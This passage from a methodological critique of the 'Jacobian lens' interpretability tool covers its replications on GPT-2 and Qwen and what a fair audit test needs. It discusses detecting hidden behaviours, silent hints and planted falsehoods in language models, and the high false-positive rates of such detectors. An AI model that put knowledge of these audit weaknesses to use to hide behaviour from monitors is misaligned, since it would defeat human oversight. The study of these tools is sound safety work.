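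The researchers then applied the method to models trained to accept statements marked as facts in the prompt. Falsity words were no more common in the readout for false statements than for true ones, which suggests that these models accept the statements. This inference is harder to justify because it relies on the absence of words, and a model can act on a concept that never appears in the readout. The comparison also favoured the expected result, since the original model read sentences written by another model, and some of its apparent scepticism could come from reading text it would not have produced.

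In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) wrote 124 pairs of prompts to test Minerva-7B, an Italian language model. Each pair had a risky prompt and a matched control that differed only in the words that made the first one risky. In 79 pairs, the model either complied with both prompts or refused both. The lens compared words of compliance with words of caution and showed a difference in 2 of 12 risk categories after correction for multiple tests. With about ten pairs per category, the test could easily have missed real differences in the other ten categories.

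In a second experiment, they planted a falsehood in the prompt and looked for cases where the model repeated it even though the true answer was visible in the readout. Ablating the lens direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases. Ablating a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction restored it in none. These controls are useful, but they omit the most obvious one, forbidding the model to output the false word. The next most likely word might often have been the correct answer. They also report the effect for directions taken directly from the unembedding, without a Jacobian, so the experiment gives little evidence that the derivative was needed.

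### The failed replication on GPT-2

The GPT-2 replication, which found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token, also tested both on words further ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse here too, even though its average includes effects on later positions, which should have made it better suited to this test. At one late layer of GPT-2 Small, it gave the words one to five tokens ahead a log-probability 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens did, which makes them thousands of times less likely. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from about 5 units for the next word to about 7 for the fifth.

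The replicator found that token frequency can strongly affect these scores. Both lenses end with the same processing, which includes a constant for each token, and these constants had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A lens can therefore recover many next tokens by ranking common ones, such as commas, highly. After the replicator removed the constants, the median rank of the correct token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still ranked the correct token higher, so frequency did not explain the Jacobian lens's failure, but the original ranks had overstated how well both lenses recovered the token.

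Recovering the next token may not be a fair test. Barez and colleagues describe the lens as intended to show what the model is computing rather than what it will predict. Suppose a model is about to write a comma while it holds the concept "spider" for a later answer. A perfect readout of that concept would rank "spider" first and score badly. Words a few tokens ahead are a fairer target, but most of them also depend on grammar and local context rather than on a concept the model is holding.

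GPT-2 is also an awkward choice because the logit lens works unusually well on it. In another test on GPT-2 Medium, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the averaged Jacobian made the Jacobian lens slightly better than the logit lens at one middle layer. This change moves the Jacobian lens toward the logit lens, so the raw average may give too much weight to a few dominant directions on this model. The result comes from a small sample and still uses next-token prediction as its standard. A more informative replication would use hidden concepts that GPT-2 can be shown to infer, though a model this small may not handle many two-step questions.

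### The replication on Qwen

The reviewer Anthropic commissioned and two junior researchers reproduced several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with the lens fitted to only 25 texts. They also found that the lens often listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as a crossword clue or a line of verse without context. Anthropic had not reported this. Steering against those tokens made the model worse at working out the context.

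This is a good example of the lens suggesting a hypothesis that nobody had thought of. It is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true, because steering can also damage a model in unrelated ways, and the researchers call the finding preliminary. The reviewer likewise considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about why a model did something but less useful for confirming them, and he wanted more data on its false positives. The tests on silent hints and unspoken recognition support his judgement, since the lens gave some information in both but did not detect either reliably.

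### What a fair test of the lens needs

A fair test should include a baseline that uses only text. In the test with silent hints, the lens beat guessing by 0.246, while word counts alone beat guessing by 0.190. The baseline should be given all the text that fed into the activations, including the model's reasoning. Word counts are also a weak baseline for a real audit, where the obvious alternative is to have a strong language model read the transcript.

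The test also needs control models without the hidden behaviour. With the dog photographs, a map that highlights the planted tag proves little if it also highlights the tag in a network that ignores it. For a language model, the best control is one trained similarly on the same subject but without the behaviour, because the lens may only be picking up the topics of recent training documents.

Researchers should fix the word list, layers and positions before they see the labels. If 22 useless readouts had AUCs with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of them would score about 0.69 by luck. Real word lists overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for much of a modest result. Researchers can still search for good words if they do so on one set of models and report the score on another. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, set aside 12 of their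 models for developing tools.

Finally, the test needs a false-positive rate, which an AUC does not provide. *AuditBench* doesn't either, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour and it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. Suppose a detector catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.82 allows if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the real cases were the 198 positions that the NLAs flagged, out of roughly 94,000 in the Opus 4.6 audits, this detector would catch 99 of them and raise about 9,400 false alarms, so only one alarm in 96 would be real.

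For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in testing, researchers would need about 3,000 independent control cases to be 95 percent confident that its true rate was below 0.1 percent.
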